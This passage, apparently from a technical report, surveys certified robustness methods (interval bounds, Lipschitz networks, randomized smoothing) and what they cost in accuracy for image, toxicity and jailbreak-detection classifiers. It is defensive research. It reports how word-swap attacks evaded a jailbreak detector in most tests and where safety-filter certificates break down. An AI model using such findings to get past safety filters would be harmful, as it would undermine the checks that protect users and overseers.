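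Weights that produce wide intervals raise the loss, so training favours networks whose intervals stay narrow. These tend to be simpler than an ordinary network for the same task, and they can miss distinctions that the ordinary network would make. The size of the permitted alteration controls this exchange. Developers usually increase it gradually from zero, and they often mix the two losses:

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · worst-case loss.

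At κ = 0 this is ordinary training. Raising κ gives more weight to certificates and less to the labels of unaltered inputs.

Tighter methods bound each unit's output between two straight lines instead of two numbers. Their errors arise mainly at units whose input could be either positive or negative, because ReLU bends at zero. If the input ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, the upper line is 0.15 above the true output when the input is zero. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, replaced the units that contributed most to such errors with linear functions, then trained the network further on attacked images. More images received certificates, even without certified training. A linear function needs no approximation, but using one removes a bend that the network could have used to separate classes.

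Certificates from IBP and from Lipschitz layers usually use different measures of distance, so a vendor who quotes a radius must also give the norm to show what the certificate covers. IBP typically lets every input value change by up to ε (the ℓ∞ norm), while Lipschitz certificates for images usually limit the Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm). Han and Kim's ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, allows changes with a Euclidean size of up to 0.43, three times the common ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. But changing a single value by 0.1 is within that ℓ2 radius and far outside the ℓ∞ one.

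### Noise training for randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing leaves the network's design alone. The developer chooses a noise level σ and trains the classifier on copies of the examples with random Gaussian noise added to every value, keeping the correct labels. This prepares it for the vote over noisy copies. If pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up, the certified ℓ2 radius is

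σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)].

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve: Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With two labels, pB is 1 − pA, so the radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). At σ = 0.25, if the classifier labels 90% of a request's noisy copies "harmful", the radius is 0.32. If it labels 99% of them "harmful", the radius is 0.58.

Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz certificate in another form. Averaging over noise smooths out jumps in the original classifier, and Φ⁻¹(pA) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the input. Dividing Φ⁻¹(pA) by 1/σ gives the radius. This bound depends only on the noise, so the method works with any classifier.

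Raising the noise level σ can increase the radius, but it lowers clean accuracy. If pA stayed at 99%, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 would increase the radius from 0.58 to 2.33. But more noise hides more of the input, which can lower pA. If pA fell to 60% at σ = 1, the radius would be only 0.25, and inputs that the classifier can recognise only from fine detail would get the wrong label.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from votes. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, put the usual number at several thousand per input. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, report that researchers typically accept a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. At that error rate, 1,000 unanimous votes establish only that pA is at least 99.3%, so with two labels and σ = 0.25 the radius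 cannot exceed 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous votes the limit rises to 0.95, so a larger radius requires more computation as well as a loss of accuracy.

### Accuracy on image benchmarks

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000. The table gives results from Lai and colleagues for BRONet, from Hu and colleagues for LipNeXt, and from Prach and Lampert for the ordinary network. All radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An alteration of size 36/255 could change one colour value by 14% of its range, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

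| Dataset and model | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 94% | – | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, extra generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10, larger LipNeXt, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
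| ImageNet, BRONet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% | – |
| ImageNet, BRONet, extra generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% | – |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for 1 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between the best certified model, a LipNeXt at 92.7%, and an ordinary network at 94% understates the accuracy lost to certified training. The LipNeXt has 512 million parameters and trained on millions of additional generated images, which Hu, Leino and colleagues had filtered with a classifier pre-trained on 940 million photographs. The ordinary network is small and trained only on CIFAR-10. A fair comparison would give both models the same data and computing budget.

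The accuracy gap is wider when there are more categories. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have exceeded 80% accuracy for years, at least 23 points above the best certified model in the table. A safety classifier may have only two labels, which could make its task easier, but each label covers very different kinds of requests.

The two ImageNet versions of LipNeXt share an architecture, but the one trained for a radius of 1 has clean accuracy 16 points lower than the one trained for 36/255. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. AOL, an older network, has only 71.6% clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy at that radius is 49.0%, higher than that of both LipNeXt models. A ranking at one radius may therefore be wrong at another,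 so a buyer should choose the radius before comparing models.

The table omits IBP-trained networks because their ℓ∞ radii would not be comparable. According to Hu, Leino and colleagues, smoothing led the public ranking of certified classifiers in September 2023, but researchers usually test it on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images because it is slow.

### Errors in the Lipschitz constant

Every certified accuracy for a Lipschitz-limited network depends on the Lipschitz constant being correct. The power method, which estimates this constant, can make certificates too large. The faulty program in the audit described earlier belonged to GloRo, a method that trains with a margin loss. The ℓ2 radius in the demonstration was 1.58.

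Power iteration starts with a trial vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix, which gradually turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. Suppose a matrix stretches one coordinate by 3 and the other by 2, and the trial vector is (0.1, 1). The successive estimates are 2.01, 2.06, 2.24 and 2.61. If a program stopped at the second estimate, it would certify a radius of 1.46 for a margin of 3, although the true constant of 3 gives a radius of only 1. Small errors also multiply across layers. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 2% too low, the radius is 22% too large.

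A program can also introduce approximations when it constructs the layers. Lai and colleagues report that one established type of orthogonal layer can exceed a constant of 1 because the program cuts off an infinite series, and that another type lost its orthogonality during training even with high-precision arithmetic. BRONet's formula avoids such approximations. LipNeXt uses a shortened series and low-precision arithmetic to save time, and restores orthogonality after each pass through the training data. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt's certificates therefore depend on the arithmetic of the whole process. Before relying on such a model, a buyer can have someone recompute the constant from the final weights with a method that overestimates rather than underestimates it, such as Gram iteration.

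### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Some researchers have argued that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on certain tasks. If that applied to safety classification, better training could never remove the loss of accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested one possible reason, that examples of different classes lie too close together. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label in four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. The other datasets also had ample gaps, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

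They then proved that such gaps are enough. Suppose every harmful input is at least 2r away from every benign one, and define the score

F(x) = [distance to the nearest benign input − distance to the nearest harmful input] / 2r.

Each distance changes by at most one unit per unit of change in x, so F has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. At a harmful input, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1 and the certified radius is at least r. The same argument covers benign inputs, so the classifier correctly labels and certifies every input in both classes.

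In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) use this result to argue that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict. They object that the classes overlap in a well-known theoretical example of the trade-off, so nearly identical inputs can have different correct labels. They also cite a proof that, for separated classes, some function allows a simple Lipschitz check to find the exact distance to the decision boundary at every point. But they accept that a trade-off is unavoidable if the classes are not separated.

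The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. Computing its score requires knowing the distance to every possible harmful and benign input, and a developer has only a sample of these. The assumption is also less likely to hold for text. The same request can be harmless from one user and dangerous from another, in which case the distance between the two is zero. When a harmful request and a benign one differ by a single word, any classifier certified against changes to that word must get one of them wrong.

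Even where the classes are separated, training may fail because the network is too restricted or has too few examples to learn from. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) support the first explanation in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*. They trained classifiers to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When they used GloRo's loss with too large a target margin, the boundary became almost straight and cut through both crescents. Their own loss allowed a larger Lipschitz constant, adjusted the target margin to match, and separated the crescents with the desired margin. In their image experiments, it raised certified accuracy by several percentage points while maintaining or improving clean accuracy. Some of the usual drop in accuracy thus came from the loss function rather than robustness itself.

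Prach and Lampert put more weight on the shortage of data. They built one Lipschitz-limited network for CIFAR-10 and changed only the loss. The first version depended only on the relative sizes of the scores, so a large margin brought no benefit. Clean accuracy was 93.2%, and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 was zero. A version that rewarded large scores gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. No setting in between did well on both. The architecture can therefore represent an accurate classifier, and clean accuracy drops by 16 points only when the network is also trained for certified robustness.

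Their theoretical example shows how this can happen. Each input has 20 strong features, each +1 or −1, and one faint feature whose sign gives the correct label. An ordinary classifier uses the faint feature and is always right. An attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change, so a robust classifier must predict the label from the strong ones. If the label depends on them arbitrarily, the classifier must learn a table of more than a million combinations, and 10,000 examples cover less than 1% of it. A perfect robust classifier exists, but no training method can find it from so little data.

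CIFAR-10 has a milder form of this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions along which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still labelled 85% of test images correctly, but a Lipschitz-limited network's certified accuracy was 9%, no better than guessing among ten categories. When they kept only those 512 directions, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94% to 91%, and certified accuracy barely changed, from 62% to 61%. The Lipschitz-limited network had therefore gained little from the faint details that gave the ordinary network its last three percentage points of accuracy.

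Certified accuracy improves with more training data. In experiments on parts of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points at 36/255. Generated images seem to help less. Adding about four million of them to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images doubled the set more than six times, but raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at 36/255 by only six points, from 73.2% to 79.2%. At 108/255 the gain was larger, from 43.3% to 54.9%.

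Whether data or model capacity limits accuracy more seems to depend on the task. Prach and Lampert's networks reached nearly perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but did much worse on new images, which suggests a lack of data. On ImageNet, a far larger dataset, LipNeXt kept improving as it grew. In tests on 400 of the categories, quadrupling its width raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. A developer of a safety classifier would need to compare its accuracy on training and new examples and also test whether a larger model does better, and should expect data to be the main limit for any harm with few known examples.

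### Why transformers are harder to certify

Most safety classifiers are transformers, and the image results do not carry over to them because of attention, the operation that lets each token draw on the others. For a sequence x of tokens, each represented by d numbers, an attention layer computes

softmax(xW_Q W_Kᵀxᵀ / √d) · xW_V,

where the W's are weight matrices and softmax turns scores into shares that add up to 1. The input appears both in the shares and in the values that they multiply.

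A small example with three tokens shows the effect. Each token is a single number, 0, R or −R, and all the weights are 1. The first token gives each of the three an equal share, so its output is 0. If it moves slightly, to δ, its share for R rises and its share for −R falls, and its output changes by about δ(2R² + 1)/3. The change is amplified 67 times for R = 10 and 6,667 times for R = 100. R can be arbitrarily large, so no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) specifies that the problem concerns unbounded inputs. If the inputs have a maximum size, a finite constant exists, but in this example it grows with the square of that size.

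Researchers have designed replacements for parts of the transformer. One compares tokens by their distance instead of their product. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* notes that the resulting Lipschitz constant no longer depends on the magnitude of the input but still depends on the length of the sequence. Another design, LipsFormer, replaces several parts, including the step that rescales each token's numbers to a standard spread. The usual version of that step can greatly magnify tiny differences when the numbers are almost equal.

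The most direct evidence on lost accuracy comes from language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained 145-million-parameter transformers to predict the next token of internet text. An ordinary model was right 39.4% of the time, while one with a Lipschitz constant below 10 was right only 21.2% of the time. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the proven bound on the Lipschitz constant rise to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of 10⁻²⁶³, which is too small to be useful.

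The bound, a product over all the layers, probably exaggerates how sensitive the model is. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the enormous bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Better training can also lower a bound without reducing accuracy. In a test on CIFAR-10, Newhouse and colleagues trained two simple networks to the same 45% clean accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Predicting the next token is also harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, so a safety classifier might lose less than the 18 points that separated the two language models. But a tighter bound would have to be hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller to support a certificate.

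A developer who wants certificates for a transformer can use smoothing, erase-and-check or a proof about the last layer alone, with the drawbacks described earlier. The remaining option is to use a network without attention. LipNeXt moves information between neighbouring positions by shifting part of each position's numbers to the next, which does not increase the Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues describe a version for sequences but test only on images, where nearby positions usually matter most. In a long request, the words that reveal a harmful purpose may be far apart, and such a network would need many layers to connect them.

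## What certified training has cost text and safety classifiers

Few researchers have measured how much accuracy text classifiers lose through certified training, and fewer have measured it for safety classifiers. The reported losses range from nothing to nearly all of the harmful inputs the classifier used to catch. The loss depends heavily on which alterations the certificate covers.

### Synonym swaps in ordinary text

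The first measurements come from tasks unrelated to safety. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used IBP to certify small networks against synonym swaps. The two tasks were labelling film reviews as positive or negative and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An attacker could replace each word with any of up to eight similar words, so a typical film review had about 10³¹ permitted versions.

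| Task and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews, IBP | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Sentence inference, ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Sentence inference, IBP | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Certified training lowered clean accuracy by eight percentage points on reviews and four on sentence inference. True accuracy against the worst possible swaps lies between the last two columns. For the IBP networks, those columns differ by at most 2.3 points, so the certificates capture nearly all of the networks' robustness.

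Training on randomly altered copies of the examples, which takes less compute, achieved 35.2% accuracy under attack on reviews and 68.5% on sentence inference, but produced almost no certificates. On sentence inference, it therefore provided most of the measured robustness without the proof.

The IBP network for reviews labelled only 86% of its training examples correctly, a lower share than the ordinary network got right on new reviews. Making it deeper or wider did not help. By contrast, Prach and Lampert's image networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but failed on new images. More training data would probably not have recovered the review network's eight points, but Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might.

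They also tested the simpler idea of treating all neighbouring words as the same word. Because neighbours have neighbours of their own, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". IBP avoids this by checking only the direct neighbours of each word.

Smoothing seems to reduce accuracy less on the same reviews. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) replaced every word in each noisy copy with a random choice from up to K related words. The table shows the results for a convolutional network.

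| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Up to K = 100, adding noise produced many more certificates with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Beyond that, both the number of certificates and clean accuracy fell. With BERT as the classifier, certified accuracy reached 87.4%. Clean accuracy can't be lower than certified accuracy, and an ordinary BERT scored 91%, so smoothing lowered BERT's clean accuracy by at most about four points.

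These results may not carry over to other tasks. On Amazon reviews, certified accuracy was only 24.9% for SAFER and 14.0% for Jia and colleagues' method.

### Toxic comments and gaps between groups

Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, applied both methods to toxicity classification, a safety task. They trained a convolutional network with IBP and BERT with SAFER. They used Jigsaw, a collection of 1.8 million online comments, and tested on 97,320 more.

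| Classifier | AUC | Certified accuracy | False-alarm gap | Recall gap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.957 | 0.270 | 0.197 | 0.311 | 0.508 |
| Convolutional, IBP | 0.913 | 0.934 | 0.005 | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.914 | 0.950 | 0.290 | 0.263 | 0.553 |
| BERT, SAFER | 0.918 | 0.967 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.286 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. IBP therefore doubled the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, from 4.3% to 8.7%. AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how much recall the classifier lost at the low false-alarm rates that safety classifiers need.

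SAFER did not reduce AUC, but it had little room to improve certified accuracy, which was already 0.950 for the ordinary BERT. That BERT also had a lower AUC than the much simpler convolutional network, which suggests it was poorly tuned. On a second task, predicting people's occupations from their biographies, SAFER reduced accuracy from 79.6% to 74.4%.

The AUC figures are also rough. When Pruksachatkun and colleagues added pairs such as "he" and "she" to the permitted swaps, the classifiers had to withstand more alterations, yet AUC rose to 0.947 with IBP and 0.968 with SAFER. If such close variants differ by three to five points, the 4.4-point loss from IBP is only approximate.

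The gaps compare comments that mention different groups, such as women, transgender people or gay people. For each group z, let f_z be the classifier's recall on comments that mention the group, and let f be its recall on all comments. The recall gap is

Σ_z |f_z − f|.

The false-alarm gap uses false-alarm rates instead of recall, and the total gap is the sum of the two gaps. If the recall gap adds up the differences for all nine gender and orientation labels in the study, the ordinary convolutional network's recall gap of 0.311 averages 3.5 percentage points per group.

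A classifier with a small gap between groups can still perform poorly for all of them. Three hypothetical classifiers and two groups illustrate this.

| Classifier | Recall overall | Recall, group A | Recall, group B | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 60% | 90% | 0.30 |
| Certified | 40% | 35% | 42% | 0.07 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The certified classifier misses more toxic comments about both groups than the ordinary one does, but its recall gap between the groups is less than a quarter as large. The classifier that flags nothing has no gap in either recall or false alarms. Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge that zero recall for every group would produce a recall gap of zero.

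The study reports only the gaps between groups, not each group's recall, so it is unclear whether IBP made detection fairer or only reduced it. Indirect evidence suggests that the classifier flagged fewer comments. Spread over nine groups, a false-alarm gap of 0.005 is an average difference of less than 0.1 percentage points. Rates that close are easiest to reach when a classifier flags hardly any benign comments, and with a lower AUC it would then probably catch fewer toxic ones too. It must still have flagged some comments, because the recall gap was 0.179.

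Pruksachatkun and colleagues analyzed the most influential words in 488 comments that the ordinary convolutional network had wrongly flagged and the IBP network had passed. Gender words appeared among a comment's five most influential words 37 times for the ordinary network and 23 times for the IBP network. This may explain why those false alarms disappeared. But the sample contains no toxic comments, so it cannot show whether the IBP network missed more of them.

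Certified accuracy has the same weakness as the gap measure. A classifier that flags nothing is certifiably correct on every benign comment, so if 92% of the test comments were benign, its certified accuracy would be 0.92. Without the share of toxic comments in the test set, the rise from 0.270 to 0.934 does not show how many toxic comments gained protection. The researchers also selected training settings partly for small gaps. The version that combined IBP with a method that reweights the training examples had the smallest total gap, 0.165, but also the lowest AUC, 0.889.

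### A recurrent classifier with a penalty

The most direct recent attempt to certify a safety classifier is by Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*. A state space model is a type of recurrent model. In the simplest, linear version,

x_t = A·x_{t−1} + B·u_t and s_t = C·x_t + D·u_t,

where u_t is the embedding of token t, x_t is the state, s_t is the score, and A, B, C and D are matrices that training sets. A score above zero after the last token means "toxic".

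The certificate covers a shift of up to δ in every value of every embedding. IBP encloses the possible states in a box that can grow at each step. Let a be the largest row sum of A, ignoring signs, and let b be the same quantity for B. After t tokens, each side of the box lies at most

δ · b · (1 − aᵗ) / (1 − a)

from its centre. If a is below 1, this limit never exceeds δb/(1 − a), however long the text is. Training therefore adds a penalty whenever a exceeds 1.

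The penalised classifier ended with a = 0.999 and the ordinary one with a = 1.091. After 64 tokens, the formula gives 62δb for the penalised classifier and about 2,900δb for the ordinary one, so a small difference in a has a large effect for long texts.

Thapliyal overstates the case in calling a < 1 the exact threshold between classifiers that can and cannot be certified, because the ordinary classifier could still be certified at small radii. A row sum above 1 also does not always make a disturbance keep growing. If A has the rows (0.5, 0.6) and (0, 0.5), then a is 1.1, but a disturbance of (1, 1) becomes (1.1, 0.5), then (0.85, 0.25), then (0.575, 0.125), and continues to shrink toward zero. A less restrictive penalty might therefore be enough.

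Thapliyal trained both classifiers on 10,000 comments from the Jigsaw collection and tested certificates on 600 others. The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that had a certificate.

| Radius δ | Toxic, ordinary | Toxic, penalised | Benign, ordinary | Benign, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 24.2% | 58.8% | 43.1% | 59.3% |
| 0.0005 | 6.1% | 23.5% | 10.1% | 38.4% |
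| 0.001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0.4% | 27.3% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 5.9% | 0% | 13.5% |

For both classes together, the penalty raised the certified share at the smallest radius from 41% to 59%. Thapliyal gives the second figure as 68% when discussing another experiment, but the detailed results support 59%. The figures for text length are also inconsistent. At the same radius, the ordinary classifier's certified share falls to zero by 32 tokens in one passage but is 42% at 64 tokens in another.

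With the penalty, toxic and benign comments were certified equally often at the smallest radius, but toxic comments were certified less often at larger radii. Toxic comments had an average score of only 0.14, and at a radius of 0.001 the range of possible scores typically extended 0.11 to 0.18 to either side, often far enough to cross zero. Thapliyal concludes that larger margins would help more than a stronger penalty.

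The figures for toxic comments come from a very small sample. The penalised classifier's percentages match 20, 8, 4 and 2 out of 34, so the 11.8% at a radius of 0.001 represents four comments. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 27%, and chance could account for much of the difference from the benign comments. The 34 are only the toxic comments that the classifier caught, so certified recall, which also counts the ones it missed, would be lower.

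According to Thapliyal, the penalty left clean accuracy flat or slightly higher. The percentages for both classes fit 331 correct verdicts on 600 comments (55%) for the penalised classifier and 300 (50%) for the ordinary one. A classifier that is wrong about half the time has little accuracy to lose, so the experiment cannot establish how much accuracy a useful classifier would lose under the penalty.

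The radii are also tiny. Thapliyal compared them with the distances between the embeddings of related words. A radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. A radius of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms, and 0.005 overlaps the typical range for synonyms. At 0.002, only 12.7% of correctly classified comments still had a certificate. The comparison is rough, because swapping a word changes one embedding a lot, while the certificate allows small shifts in all of them. Jia and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing their boxes around the actual synonyms.

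### A jailbreak detector and a simpler rival

Thapliyal also built a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The detector passes token embeddings from Mamba-130M, a small language model, through two recurrent layers. Thapliyal compared it with a linear probe, which averages the same embeddings and computes a weighted sum.

The probe was the better detector. On AdvBench, which has 520 harmful instructions, the recurrent detector missed three and the probe none. On HarmBench, which has 400 harmful requests in several categories, the recurrent detector missed five and the probe two. The recurrent detector's miss rates were highest for harassment and bullying (1 of 25) and copyright (3 of 100). Thapliyal attributes this to the training data, in which most harmful requests contain direct verbs such as "make" and "create". But with so few misses,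 the ranking of categories could easily change in another sample.

Those results use the default threshold, at which the recurrent detector flagged 55.7% of benign prompts on sensitive topics such as security, chemistry and medicine. A higher threshold reduced the reported false-alarm rate to 1.0%, and the detector still caught 99.0% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the benchmark closest to its training data. The JailbreakBench result does not show how many AdvBench and HarmBench requests the detector would miss at that threshold.

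The recurrent detector has no certificate. Thapliyal limits the proof to the linear toxicity model, and the detector includes a nonlinear normalisation step. In tests with 30 directly worded requests, attacks that replaced words evaded the detector in 28, and attacks that also used the detector's weights evaded it in all 30.

Thapliyal nevertheless presents certifiability as the recurrent design's advantage and states that the probe cannot be certified at any radius. This is incorrect. The probe's score is s = w · ū + b, where ū is the average of the token embeddings, w holds the weights and b is a constant. If every value of every embedding shifts by at most δ, every value of the average also shifts by at most δ. The score then changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The certified radius is therefore

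|s| / ‖w‖₁.

With w = (3, −1), b = −1 and an average embedding of (1, 0.5), the score is 1.5, the absolute weights sum to 4, and the radius is 1.5/4 = 0.375. Lowering the first value and raising the second by exactly 0.375 brings the score to zero, so no larger radius is possible. The rule for weighted sums that Jia and colleagues use in IBP gives the same result, which holds for texts of any length and requires no special training.

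A probe of this kind could even be certified against word replacements. Each token contributes separately to the average, so a program can compute the largest change that replacing each token could cause, then add up the largest few. The operator would then know how many replaced tokens the verdict can withstand, which is easier to interpret than a radius in embedding space. Short requests would probably get the weakest guarantees, because each token makes up a larger part of the average.

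In this comparison, choosing the detector with the simpler certificate would not have reduced accuracy. The size of its certified radii would depend on its weights and scores. The benchmarks also consist mostly of openly harmful requests, which a detector can recognize from vocabulary alone. An average ignores word order, so the probe must give the same score to any two requests that contain the same tokens.

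### Safety filters certified by smoothing

Researchers have also used smoothing to certify much larger models. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned several language models into safety classifiers by asking them whether a request was harmful. They chose a prompt that produced no false alarms on several sets of normal requests.

To cover replacements anywhere in a request, the researchers randomly replaced each token with a probability of 10%. On AdvBench, the certificates covered an average of 1.54 replaced tokens with Llama-3-8B and 2.02 with GPT-4o. They put the ceiling at 2.12, based on human judgement of when a request stops being harmful. There is a ceiling because changing one word of "how to make a bomb" can turn it into a question about cake, and a correct classifier should then change its label.

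For text added at the end, with a replacement probability of 25%, the certificates for Llama-3-8B covered an average of 6.41 tokens. Erase-and-check can cover any length the operator chooses, but longer lengths require more checks. Raising the noise level extends the smoothing certificates, but Chen and colleagues point out that heavy noise over the whole text makes harmful and benign requests indistinguishable. With that much noise, the certified radius drops to zero if the operator allows no false alarms.

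These certificates treat replacing a word with a near-synonym as just as large a change as replacing it with an unrelated word. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* proposes a finer measure that combines the number of changed tokens with how far their embeddings move. The paper certifies text-generating models rather than separate safety classifiers.

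Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certified a filter for combinations of text and images in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They used LLaVA-Guard, an existing safety classifier, and 400 memes in which the text and the image each looked safe alone but were unsafe together. The certificate covers text added at the end and small changes to the image at the same time. Since every meme was unsafe, the reported accuracy is recall. The table gives clean recall without noise on the image.

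| Share of tokens replaced | Noise only on added text | Noise on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 75.7% |
| 25% | 94.9% | 32.4% |
| 50% | 88.8% | 3.8% |

At a replacement rate of 25%, protecting against added text lowered clean recall by about five percentage points, while protecting against changes anywhere in the text lowered it by 68. In these memes, one or two words often determine whether the combination of image and text is unsafe, and applying noise to the whole text tends to erase them.

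Adding image noise had a smaller effect. With 25% noise on added text, clean recall was 94.0% at an image noise level of 0.5 and 91.0% at a level of 1. Certified recall for up to three added tokens and an image change of Euclidean size 0.5 was far lower, at 38% for the lower noise level and 36% for the higher one. Almost no certificates remained with five or more added tokens.

The starting point is 100% because Delattre and colleagues kept only memes that LLaVA-Guard already flagged. The table therefore measures how much smoothing reduces detection, not how much harmful content the filter catches in practice. Few inputs outside this sample are, like these memes, unsafe only in combination. In MM-SafetyBench, a broader benchmark, only 7.5% of the 1,680 samples were.

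The main test also contains no benign inputs, so it provides no false-alarm rate. This matters because the smoothed filter flags an input if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, so with 10,000 copies, one is enough. If LLaVA-Guard wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 noisy copies of a benign meme, the smoothed filter would block that meme 63% of the time. Some of the reported results appear to use a higher threshold. In one comparison, none of 100 memes exceeded the threshold, although the filter flagged 12% of their noisy copies on average.

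Certification also requires a lot of computation. With 10,000 noisy copies, the full certificate took about 500 seconds per input on an H100, a high-end AI chip. At that speed, a million inputs would take roughly 139,000 hours on one chip. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes to both text and image. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, reduce the computation for text by extracting the core meaning of a prompt before adding noise. They also discard noisy copies whose meaning has drifted. They report stronger guarantees and less computation than earlier certified methods, including in tests against jailbreaks.

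## Measuring the loss by group

Because harmful requests are rare, certified training can cut a classifier's recall on them by more than half while hardly changing its overall accuracy.

### Why overall accuracy hides the loss

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out the best possible robust classifier for two classes of inputs that follow bell curves. Harmful inputs scatter around a point μ and benign inputs around −μ, with a spread of 1 in every direction. If a share π of all inputs is harmful, the imbalance between the classes is

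q = ln((1 − π)/π),

which is zero for equal classes and grows as harm becomes rarer. The ordinary classifier with the fewest errors flags an input x when x · μ > q/2.

Now suppose an attacker can shift any input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, where ε is less than ‖μ‖. According to Theorem 4.1 of the paper, the classifier with the fewest errors under attack flags x when

x · μ > ½ · q/(1 − ε/‖μ‖).

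The only difference is that q becomes q/(1 − ε/‖μ‖). Requiring robustness therefore has the same effect as making harmful inputs rarer. The attacker can push inputs from each class towards the other by up to ε, so an input's position is weaker evidence of its class, and the classifier relies more on the fact that most inputs are benign.

With ‖μ‖ = 2, 1% harmful inputs and ε = 1, q is 4.6. Robustness doubles it to 9.2, the value it would have if only about one input in 9,800 were harmful. On the line through the two centres, harmful inputs average 2 and benign inputs average −2. The threshold moves from 1.15 to 2.30, beyond the average harmful input.

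| | Ordinary | Robust | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.72% | 99.38% | 99.00% |
| Clean recall | 80% | 38% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.082% | 0.0009% | 0% |
| Certified recall, radius 1 | 44% | 10% | 0% |
| Certified accuracy, radius 1 | 97.87% | 99.05% | 99.00% |

Accuracy falls by a third of a percentage point, and clean recall falls by 42 points. Per million inputs, missed harms rise from about 1,970 to 6,170, while false alarms fall from about 810 to 9.

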